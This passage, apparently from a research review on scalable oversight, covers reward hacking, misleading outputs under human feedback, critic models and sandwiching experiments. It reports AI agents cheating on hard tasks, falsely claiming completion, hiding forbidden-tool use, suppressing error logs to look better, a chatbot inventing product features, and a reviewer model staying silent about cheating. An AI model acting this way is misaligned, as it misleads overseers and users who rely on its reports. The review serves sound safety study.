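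The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% is therefore good evidence of what training can do when neither the policy nor the reward has much access to the truth, but a poor estimate of what happens in a well-run pipeline. The programming result is more reliable. About 30–35% of the problem descriptions were too long and were cut off, and a limit of 384 tokens on the program may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect, but they did not retrain that model. Since the researchers wrote the reward as a rule, the programming task tests whether optimisation exploits a weakness in checking, not whether a reward model would learn that weakness from people.

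*ContextRL* (2026), which describes a training method for models that handle images as well as text, supports the critics' point about information. Its researchers collected 30,000 wrong responses that reward models had confidently accepted, then had reward models judge them again with varying amounts of reference material. The more material the reward models had, the more errors they caught.

### A salesman who knows the stock

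If the problem in the reading task was that the model could not find the right answer, a model that has the facts should behave better. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots in that position. A chatbot advised a customer choosing among three products, such as televisions. The chatbot could see a complete table of the products' features, while the customer had to ask about them.

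A larger language model played the customers and chose the better of two conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbot on these choices. They scored the true value of each purchase separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that did not meet the customer's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

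When customers gave feedback immediately after the conversation, their satisfaction rose steadily during training, while the true value of their purchases fell. That value ended below zero, so customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot said that two of the televisions had it. Neither did, although the chatbot had the correct specification in its table.

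When simulated customers gave feedback after learning how the purchase had turned out, satisfaction and true value rose together. The example fits the selection argument well, because training on customers' approval encouraged false claims when customers could not check them and discouraged such claims when they could. Simulated customers may be more gullible than real ones, and the chatbots were built on small models, but the version trained on later feedback also did better in a separate study with human participants.

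Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. They also consider the underlying risk plausible, but argue that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows little about whether, or how strongly, the incentive affects models when developers train on the judgements of hired annotators. Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason why users and annotators might differ. A user who rates replies to their own question may share the misconception in it and prefer the reply that confirms it, while an independent annotator is less likely to hold the same false belief. Their experiments did not test this conjecture.

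### Fake citations

A made-up reference is a good test case because it looks like a real one until somebody searches for it. Naboulsi asked open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. The study compared versions from successive stages of training, before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations made post-trained models fabricate much more, but did not have this effect on most of the models without post-training.

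Naboulsi also fitted a simple preference model to surface features of the citations, without any information about whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained models' outputs higher 86% of the time, mainly because those outputs contained more citations. An evaluator who counted references without opening them would have made the same choice.

The study doesn't show that rewards caused the fabrication. Naboulsi preregistered a prediction that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, but it did not. A model that has only learned to follow instructions might also make up references when asked for them. Naboulsi's answer to whether this was reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", and settling it would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

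### Reviewers who were not told what to look for

Some of the most detailed observations of models closer to the frontier come from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. His *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes months of giving Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 long, difficult tasks that a program can't easily check. The models often skipped the harder parts of a task and reported that they had finished. On very hard tasks, they sometimes cheated without making this clear in their reports.

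Greenblatt used other instances of the models as reviewers, with mixed success. They were much less likely to miss cheating when he told them to look for it and described the kind he had in mind. Confident write-ups sometimes persuaded them that a failed task had succeeded, occasionally even when their instructions named the exact kind of cheating involved. In one project, several agents worked in parallel to improve a score, and one blatantly cheated. Greenblatt asked a model to compare and merge their approaches, but it did not mention the cheating, so he wasted time on the result. When he asked whether there had been cheating, it immediately said that there had.

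In this case, the reviewer had the information needed to catch the problem and answered correctly when asked about it directly, but it did not raise the problem unprompted. Training that treated the reviewer's silence as approval would have rewarded the cheating.

Greenblatt had not seen these models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. When he asked a model whether it had followed all its instructions, it would usually admit that it had not. Some cases were borderline. In one system he set up, an agent could stop only by printing a statement that it had completed a checklist, and agents sometimes printed the statement when it was false. He attributes most of the behaviour to learned habits that make work look successful, and suspects that these habits come from how developers grade tasks that are hard to check.

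This is one researcher's experience, without a control group or a count of how often each problem occurred. Greenblatt pushed the models to their limits and notes that people who work closely with them on ordinary software will see fewer such problems. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, at least for tasks like his, but expected it to persist where even experts struggle to judge the work. In the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current systems "pretty aligned" objected to the post's mood but did not dispute its particular claims.

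Naboulsi cites a more controlled experiment, in which Qi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a frontier-scale model in 80 environments they knew were open to reward hacking. The model went on to behave badly in situations very different from those environments, yet it looked as well aligned as before on an automated audit and many standard tests. The experiment shows that a developer's usual tests can miss this effect. It doesn't measure how often normal training produces it, because the researchers chose the environments for their flaws.

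Two of Greenblatt's observations suggest that selection for unnoticed faults doesn't require training. He thinks he saw more cheating when he had a model attempt a task several times and kept the attempt that looked best, the best-of-N procedure that Shapira and colleagues analysed. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less accurately if the system running it had already used similar reviews to decide what to work on. By then, the system had spent several rounds fixing whatever that kind of reviewer would notice.

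## Evaluators who see only part of the work

Greenblatt's reviewer had the evidence of cheating and did not mention it, but other evaluators never see the evidence. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands to fix a program, and the person who asked for the fix may read only its final report or skim a log. That person can reason well about what they read and still approve bad work.

Lacking information is different from lacking skill. An evaluator who never received the page of the lease containing the amendment would have missed it even with legal training. Liang and colleagues also distinguish hidden information from misjudged consequences, since even a complete record of a sales conversation can't show how the purchase will turn out.

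An evaluator's verdict can change depending on how much of the work it sees. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a model judge scored 2,849 actions from 167 runs of an agent. When the judge saw the whole run instead of only the part before each action, actions moved by an average of 3.3 places in their run's ranking. For example, opening a microwave scored poorly until the judge could see that the agent later heated a mug. The rankings based on the whole run weren't necessarily better.

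### Judging a log by what probably happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Lang, Foote and colleagues, models this problem mathematically. An agent passes through a sequence of states *s*, such as the results of each command it runs. The evaluator sees only an observation *O*(*s*), such as a log, and several different sequences may produce the same log. The evaluator therefore has beliefs *B*(*s′* | *o*), the probability they assign to sequence *s′* after seeing the log *o*.

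The evaluator is assumed to know what each sequence would be worth. Its true return *G*(*s′*) is the sum of the true rewards along the way. The evaluator's value for a log is the average return of the sequences that might lie behind it:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Evaluators then compare logs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using these averages as scores. A learner that assumes the evaluators saw everything will learn *G*_obs and treat it as *G*. In a discussion on LessWrong, Lang agreed that even a learner that already knew this function would "still be doomed".

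Developers want a policy π with a high *J*(π), the average true return of the sequences it produces. Training instead maximises *J*_obs(π), the average of *G*_obs over the same sequences.

### An installation with no error message

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a failure it hides this way subtracts 6, because the evaluator dislikes hidden failures.

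If an agent hides a failure, the log mentions only the drivers, just as it would if the agent had stopped after the drivers. Suppose the evaluator thinks these two explanations are equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, so the evaluator values the log at −2. A reported failure is worth −4. Hiding the failure therefore raises the agent's score by two points while making the true result one point worse.

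If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options after the drivers have these average values:

| Agent's choice | True value, *J* | Value to the evaluator, *J*_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the last option, even though this evaluator is not gullible. Training favors suppressing errors until the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six, or about 83%.

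A more suspicious evaluator can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the evaluator is 90% sure that a log mentioning only the drivers hides a failure. Stopping then scores −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with normal logging scores −2.5, the highest of the three options, because the log shows that the agent has hidden nothing. Training therefore selects an installation that will probably fail.

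### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To define these two failures, Lang and colleagues divide the evaluator's mistakes into overestimates and underestimates:

$$E^{+}(s)=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)), \qquad E^{-}(s)=\max(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A bar over *E* means the average over everything a policy does. The definitions compare a policy π with a reference policy π_ref, here the one that is truly best:

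- **Deceptive inflation** means that π causes more overestimation and looks better: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and *J*_obs(π) > *J*_obs(π_ref).
- **Overjustification** means that π causes less underestimation and is worse: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and *J*(π) < *J*(π_ref).

Suppressing errors in the first case is deceptive inflation, because it raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5. The doomed installation in the second case is overjustification, because it removes an average underestimate of 5.4 but lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5. The paper compares overjustification to a doctoral student spending a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail. The supervisor is better informed, but the two have no time left to plan the next steps.

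Neither definition refers to what the model knows or intends, so deceptive inflation does not have to be deception in the sense used earlier. A policy can show it because training favoured commands that leave cleaner logs.

The paper's central theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, a policy that is optimal for *J*_obs but not for *J* must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is optimal for *J* but not for *J*_obs.

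The proof is short. For any sequence, the overestimate minus the underestimate equals *G*_obs − *G*, since at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives

$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi)-\bar{E}^{-}(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)$$

The policy that training selects has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the truly best policy, so *J*_obs − *J* is larger for it. This larger difference requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with the higher *J*_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with the lower *J* is overjustification.

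The theorem makes part of the informal selection argument exact, but much of the result follows from the definitions. It classifies what has gone wrong whenever training settles on a policy that only looks best, but gives no estimate of how often this happens or how much value is lost.

### When success leaves no trace

A second example shows why adjusting the evaluator's level of trust may not be enough. An agent has installed Python and can now install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The installation is equally likely to succeed, which adds 5 points, or fail, which subtracts 1. By default the log records only errors, so it looks the same whether the installation succeeded or the agent never tried. A verbose setting lets the evaluator confirm a success but subtracts a point, because the evaluator dislikes long logs. The table gives values relative to having Python alone.

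| Agent's choice | True value | Value if silence means success with 90% probability | Value if silence means success with 10% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install with default logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Training selects an agent that does nothing if the evaluator is trusting and takes silence for success, and an agent that writes an unwanted long log if the evaluator is suspicious. Default logging is actually best, but training doesn't select it at any level of trust, because stopping produces the same silence as a successful run with default logging, without the risk of a visible error.

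Lang and colleagues prove a more general point with a similar example, in which the best action usually looks the same as a worse one but occasionally leads to a visibly different result. Whichever observation the evaluator prefers, and by however much, the best action is never the only one rated highest. As with the robot hand, the error comes from what the evaluator can see.

### Evaluators who learn from experience

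The model keeps the evaluator's beliefs fixed while the agent's behaviour changes. At the other extreme, the paper considers an evaluator who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves and how its environment works. For this evaluator, overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average, so *J*_obs equals *J* and the problem disappears. The evaluator could judge the policy correctly without seeing any logs. The paper calls this case unrealistic.

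Real evaluators fall in between. In the first CUDA example, if the agent always suppressed errors, every log that mentioned only the drivers would hide a failure. An evaluator who realised this would value such a log at −5, and normal logging would again score higher. But they would have to discover some of the hidden failures by other means, because the failures don't appear in the logs. In ordinary RLHF, the policy also trains against a reward model fitted to earlier judgements, so an evaluator's new suspicion doesn't affect training until developers collect new comparisons.

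The paper also assumes that people calculate probabilities for every possible sequence of states, though it acknowledges that they don't. It calls its assumption that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula optimistic, and expects problems to be at least as bad in practice. It also assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment. This leaves out agents that write their own final reports, which could influence the evaluator's beliefs more directly.

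### Working back to the true reward

If a learner knew the evaluator's beliefs, it could look for a true return that explains the feedback, instead of treating *G*_obs as the truth. This works in the NumPy example. Stopping after Python and a quiet success produce the same log, so the learner can infer only a weighted average of their values from feedback on that log. Other logs are unambiguous. The learner can find the penalty for a failure by comparing a failed attempt to install NumPy without Python with doing nothing. Adding that penalty back to the value of a run in which Python installed and NumPy failed gives the value of stopping after Python. The learner can then use the weighted average to work out the value of a quiet success.

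This method fails in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks normal logging and suppression are equally likely, and values the log at 11. Success may be worth 11 in both cases, but values of 1 with normal logging and 21 with suppression fit the feedback equally well. A learner that settled on the second pair would train the agent to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term partial identifiability for cases like this, where several rewards are equally plausible given the same feedback.

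Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains undetermined, apart from a constant added to every return:

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

The matrix **B** contains the evaluator's beliefs, and **Γ** adds up the rewards of individual states to give the return of each sequence. The set ker **B** contains every change to the returns that cancels out in the evaluator's averages, and im **Γ** contains every pattern of returns that rewards for individual states could produce. If only zero belongs to both sets, the feedback determines the true return, and small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred return.

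The researchers tested a learner that accounts for evaluators' beliefs on four versions of the two examples, using simulated evaluators whose beliefs it knew exactly. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four. The new learner found the best policy in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck because the feedback left the reward ambiguous. In the fourth, it still suppressed errors. This is a proof of concept, since nobody can write down a real person's beliefs about every possible run of an agent.

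### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security hole. This version also covers evaluators who see everything but lack the skill to judge it. In one example, an evaluator reads several programs and overlooks the only security hole. The feedback then contains no information about how much the evaluator minds security holes, so even a reward that favours them fits the feedback perfectly.

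The evaluator doesn't have to notice every hole for the learner to infer the right reward. Suppose they rate a sound program 5 and an otherwise identical one 1 because they spot a hole in it. The learner can infer that a hole lowers the score by 4. If the evaluator misses the hole in a third program and rates it 5, a learner that knows they missed it can correct the score to 1. But the learner needs at least one example in which the evaluator noticed a hole, and it has to know which holes they missed.

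Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model to represent the features of an output, and a modified version of it to represent what the evaluator would notice. The modified version could be an earlier, less capable copy, or the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator. They have not tested the idea, and they warn that a model given this instruction may imitate a person's mistaken answer while its internal activity still represents the correct one.

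The learner can also have an incomplete view. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that has to infer hidden states before it can interpret people's preferences. More comparisons reduce the error from too little feedback but don't correct a faulty model of the hidden states.

### Giving a monitor the full record

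Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that beliefs specified by hand don't transfer to open-ended tasks. Instead, they train a second model, the monitor, to read everything the agent did and point out deceptive behaviour, with evidence. A third model checks each accusation. If it confirms the accusation, the agent loses reward. The monitor keeps learning as the agent changes.

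In one experiment, agents answered questions by searching for information, but they could also use a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. Three small open models used the tool on fewer than 1% of questions before reinforcement learning and on at least 99.7% afterwards. With a fixed monitor, they still used it on 100%, 99.7% and 37% of questions. With a trained monitor, all three rates fell to zero, and the agents answered 38–47% of questions correctly without the tool, up from 16–33% before any training.

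After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents hid their use of the forbidden tool on only 5–15% of questions, by presenting its results as normal web searches. The paper also says that this training pushed deception to nearly 100% in all three of its tasks, but its own results for a role-playing task contradict this, with the largest model's deception rate falling from 69% to 31%.

Li and colleagues' method gives the monitor the information that the original evaluator lacked, so it doesn't need to model anyone's beliefs about hidden work, but it requires a record that the agent can't edit. In the CUDA example, a monitor with a complete list of commands would see the one that suppressed the errors, even if the errors left no trace.

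## Model-written critiques as help for evaluators

A critic is a model that writes critiques, which are statements of specific flaws in an output. Unlike the monitor that Li and colleagues trained, which acts on an agent's reward, a critic gives its critiques to the evaluator, who decides what to do with them. For the tenant's lease, a useful critique would be "The amendment on page 31 changes the notice period to three months". The evaluator only has to read page 31 to check this critique, but would have to read the whole lease to find the mistake unaided.

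Critiques are useful if checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one, as is often true of bugs in code. They should help most with omissions, which are hard to notice unaided. They help less when the evaluator lacks the expertise to judge whether a critique is right. Some questions may have no easier check. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of how to solve climate change, where a critique may raise economic questions as hard as the original one.

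### Summaries with planted flaws

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. People wrote example summaries and critiques, and judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful. The model was trained to imitate these examples and judgements, without reinforcement learning. The researchers collected the data in rounds so that people could respond to the latest model's outputs. Because the same model learned both tasks, any information it had about mistakes in its summaries should also have been available when it wrote critiques.

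The researchers then asked people to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could. In one condition, people also saw eight critiques by the model and could adopt any of them with a click. With this help, they found about 50% more flaws, mostly minor ones, without taking much longer. People working alone criticised 54% of the model-written summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they criticised 78% and the average rating fell to 4.9.

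These figures can't show whether people found more real flaws or accepted more false critiques. For a better test, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and record the flaw. Other people found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid when evaluators had the model's help and 73% when they didn't, so the additional critiques were about as reliable as the ones people wrote alone.

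This is good evidence that critiques can reduce missed errors, but people given critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also fairly easy, taking people about ten minutes at most, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for harder tasks.

### Flaws that a model recognises but does not state

A critic can only help evaluators with the flaws it writes down, so Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model could recognise flawed answers that its critiques failed to explain. The model could also estimate the probability that an answer contained a flaw.

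To compare these abilities, the researchers had the model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer to which the model gave a lower probability of being flawed. In the second, the model criticised both answers, people rated how severe the alleged flaws were, and the researchers kept the answer with the milder flaw. If the first method yields better answers than the second, the model's probability estimates must contain information that its critiques leave out.

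For summaries, the probability estimates picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. The gap was similar for logic puzzles, but the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

The gap doesn't prove that the model failed to mention a particular flaw it had identified. Saunders and colleagues point out that it might recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to be poor, which would help it predict a flaw without identifying the flaw itself. Greenblatt's reviewer is a clearer case of a model leaving out something it had detected, since it didn't mention the cheating but described it correctly when asked.

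### Bugs inserted on purpose

Two years later, another OpenAI team used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on a model from the GPT-4 family (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Its main task was to criticise code that ChatGPT had written.

Training a critic on human judgements has an obvious difficulty. If contractors miss a bug, they won't reward a critique for finding it, and they may reward one that confidently describes a bug that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by having contractors insert subtle bugs into the code themselves. The training then had these steps:

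1. A contractor edited a ChatGPT answer to add a bug and described it as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule.
3. The contractor ranked three model-written critiques together with their own description of the bug.
4. A reward model learned from the rankings, and the critic trained against its scores.

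The contractors knew about at least one real bug, so they could tell which critiques had missed it. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests.

Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python also wrote critiques, typically spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. McAleese and colleagues think this is mainly because people wrote fewer comments, and secondarily because they lacked knowledge of particular software libraries.

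The model also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Critics that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones too, partly because a longer list is more likely to include any given bug. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and selected the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

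A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but raise more false alarms. The researchers don't know which setting would be best for training, because testing each one would mean collecting new data and training a new model.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms. They often deleted comments but less often added any, so they contributed little to finding bugs on this task. This fits the idea that people are better at checking alleged flaws than at finding new ones.

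McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of it not code. When the critic reported a problem, other contractors rechecked the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

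This is valuable evidence of missed errors in real training data, but the difference between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much reading a critique helps. The 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged as faulty, while the 6% appears to come from "flawless" answers in general. Some contractors may also have believed incorrect critiques.

The researchers did not test whether a model trained on assisted judgements writes better code. They warn that critics may introduce consistent errors, which could make training worse. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) describes such a problem in a different setting, where a language model criticises the steps of an automated search for good machine-learning models. The search could tolerate random mistakes by the critic, but not mistakes that kept pushing it in the same direction. The paper recommends comparing every critic with a run that has no critic.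 *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, that training on critiques from weaker supervisors improved a stronger model on reasoning and alignment benchmarks.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can check evaluators' work against a list of the bugs they inserted. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, allows a similar check on other tasks. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than most people but less than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and researchers then use experts or an answer key to check how well they did. The non-experts are in much the same position as people who supervise a system more capable than themselves, except that researchers can count their mistakes.

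Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested a simple form of help from a model by letting people chat with an Anthropic assistant before answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

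| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model at its best, but each result comes from only four people. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each task for doing better alone than the model did, since the design requires participants who know less than the model. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real supervisors would not. Even when the participants' combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions.

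### Answering what you know

People can beat a model in this way without noticing any of its mistakes. In their 2026 paper on confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that longer conversations tended to go with worse answers on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues therefore suggest that participants answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

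A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. If people who don't know an answer guess among four options, a score of 57% means that they know about 43% of the answers. Suppose they defer to the model on the other 57% of questions, and it gets 57% of those right. Their score is then

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.57 \approx 0.75$$

This matches the observed 75%, though partly by luck. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model does no worse on the questions they find hard. The pattern in the transcripts could also arise because people ask more about difficult questions. Even so, the result on exam questions is weak evidence that people can catch a model's errors. Any gain from this strategy will also shrink as models learn the answers that people now contribute.

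The results on the story questions are more encouraging. Participants could not already know the answers, and the reanalysis found no relationship between conversation length and whether the answer was right. Several said they used the model to help them search, asking it for a quotation or a distinctive term and then checking its response by finding that text in the story.

In the 192-person experiment mentioned earlier, Recchia and colleagues asked participants questions on law, medicine and Lojban that they were unlikely to be able to answer without help. Each person received four questions with two options each. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, GPT-3.5, got exactly three of the four right (75%) when asked directly. Participants averaged 55% on their own. Half of them then questioned the model freely, with advice based on the tactics that had seemed to work for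 Bowman and colleagues' participants. The other half first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, which the researchers call a one-turn debate.

| | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% |
| People who could question the model | 69% |
| People who also read a one-turn debate | 73% |

People who could only question the model did significantly worse than they would have by accepting its answers. The accuracy of those who also read the debate did not differ significantly from the model's, but the debate had no clear effect on overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments helped people answer correctly more often on the questions that the model got wrong, which were only a quarter of the total.

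Across both groups, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had argued for the right answer this time. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. Questioning a model can therefore expose errors. But since participants' overall accuracy was below 75%, they must have rejected right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

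### Evidence without a verdict

How a model presents its help may matter as much as whether the help is correct. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were correct for 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters.

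The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences it was least confident about, while a majority vote of human raters was right on 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine kinds of help for people rating the difficult sentences. When raters saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict, 86% of their ratings were correct where the verdict was right, up from 71.3% without help. But where the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Seeing only search results and quoted evidence helped less but did no detectable harm. Accuracy was then 79.3% where the hidden verdict was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help.

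Combining the fact-checker with people who saw only evidence gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. Some of the improvement from 89.3% may be due to practice, because the assisted ratings came later and raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In an even later round, the fact-checker combined with people who had no help reached 90.3%. By then, showing evidence no longer helped raters on the difficult sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and its confidence, made them less accurate than having no help. Assistance that helps new evaluators may therefore harm experienced ones.

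Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested two other kinds of help on a broader set of 3,957 items, some of which required judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The first test had 416 raters across all conditions, and those with help from Anthropic's Sonnet saw up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. In the second, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

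The researchers separated the items that the model got right on its own from those it got wrong. If *a* is the model's accuracy, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are people's accuracy on the two groups of items, then people's overall accuracy is

$$a\,q_1 + (1-a)\,q_0$$

Gemini was right on about 63% of the items. With its help, people's accuracy on those items rose by 11.5 points, which added about 7.3 points to overall accuracy. On the items Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, which subtracted about 5.3 points. Overall accuracy therefore rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, even though people caught far fewer of Gemini's mistakes. With Sonnet's help, accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

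*q*₀ matters more for preventing missed errors, and reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden the drop. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not run a randomised comparison, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. Both methods also showed people the model's own answers. A critique should instead give people a reason to doubt an answer, so these results don't show that critiques would have the same effect.

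### Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason

A critic can correctly reject an answer but name the wrong flaw. An evaluator who checks the alleged flaw and finds no error may then accept the answer. To measure this, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*FindTheFlaws*, 2026) collected solutions to difficult problems, along with expert notes on what was wrong with the flawed ones. They asked models whether each solution was correct and, if not, where the error was. Another model compared the stated error with the expert's note.

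The table shows the best model's result on each measure. F1 combines the share of correct solutions that the model accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

| Material | Correct or flawed? (F1) | Named the real error | Human experts who named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% | Not tested |
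| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | Not tested | 40% | 26% |

The figures for verdicts and errors use different scales, so the difference between them is meaningless, but models can be compared on each. On the science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as accurate as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at naming the errors. The three models would have seemed similarly good critics if only their verdicts had been scored.

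Everyone did worst when an argument reached the right conclusion for bad reasons. Human experts also disagreed a lot about these arguments, so some of the models' apparent failures may reflect ambiguity. The medical comparison used a single clinician, and a panel might have done better. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

The same problem can arise when developers train a critic. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to grade mathematical proofs by matching experts' scores. The model could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score even if the flaws it reported were invented. The developers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and used its feedback to train the first.

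A developer can also reward a critic for the effect of its criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) compares a model's answers before and after a critique stage. The reward is +1 if a wrong answer becomes right and −1 if a right answer becomes wrong. It is 0.6 for keeping a right answer and −0.1 for keeping a wrong one, so the model has little incentive to change answers blindly. This discourages false alarms that spoil good answers, but the developer must know which answers are right.

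### When the critic finds nothing

If a critic reports no flaws, the output may be good, or the critic may have missed something. Let *w* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the critic flags, and *f* the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. The chance that an unflagged output is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{w(1-c)}{w(1-c)+(1-w)(1-f)}$$

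Suppose 30 of 100 outputs are wrong, and a critic model flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the 70 good ones. That leaves 12 wrong outputs and 63 good ones unflagged, so 16% of the unflagged outputs are wrong. This is better than the original 30%, but an evaluator who read the critic's silence as approval would still accept those 12 wrong outputs.

A critic that flags more outputs misses fewer errors but wastes more of the evaluator's time. The second critic in this invented example flags 80% of wrong outputs and 35% of good ones.

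| | Cautious critic | Eager critic |
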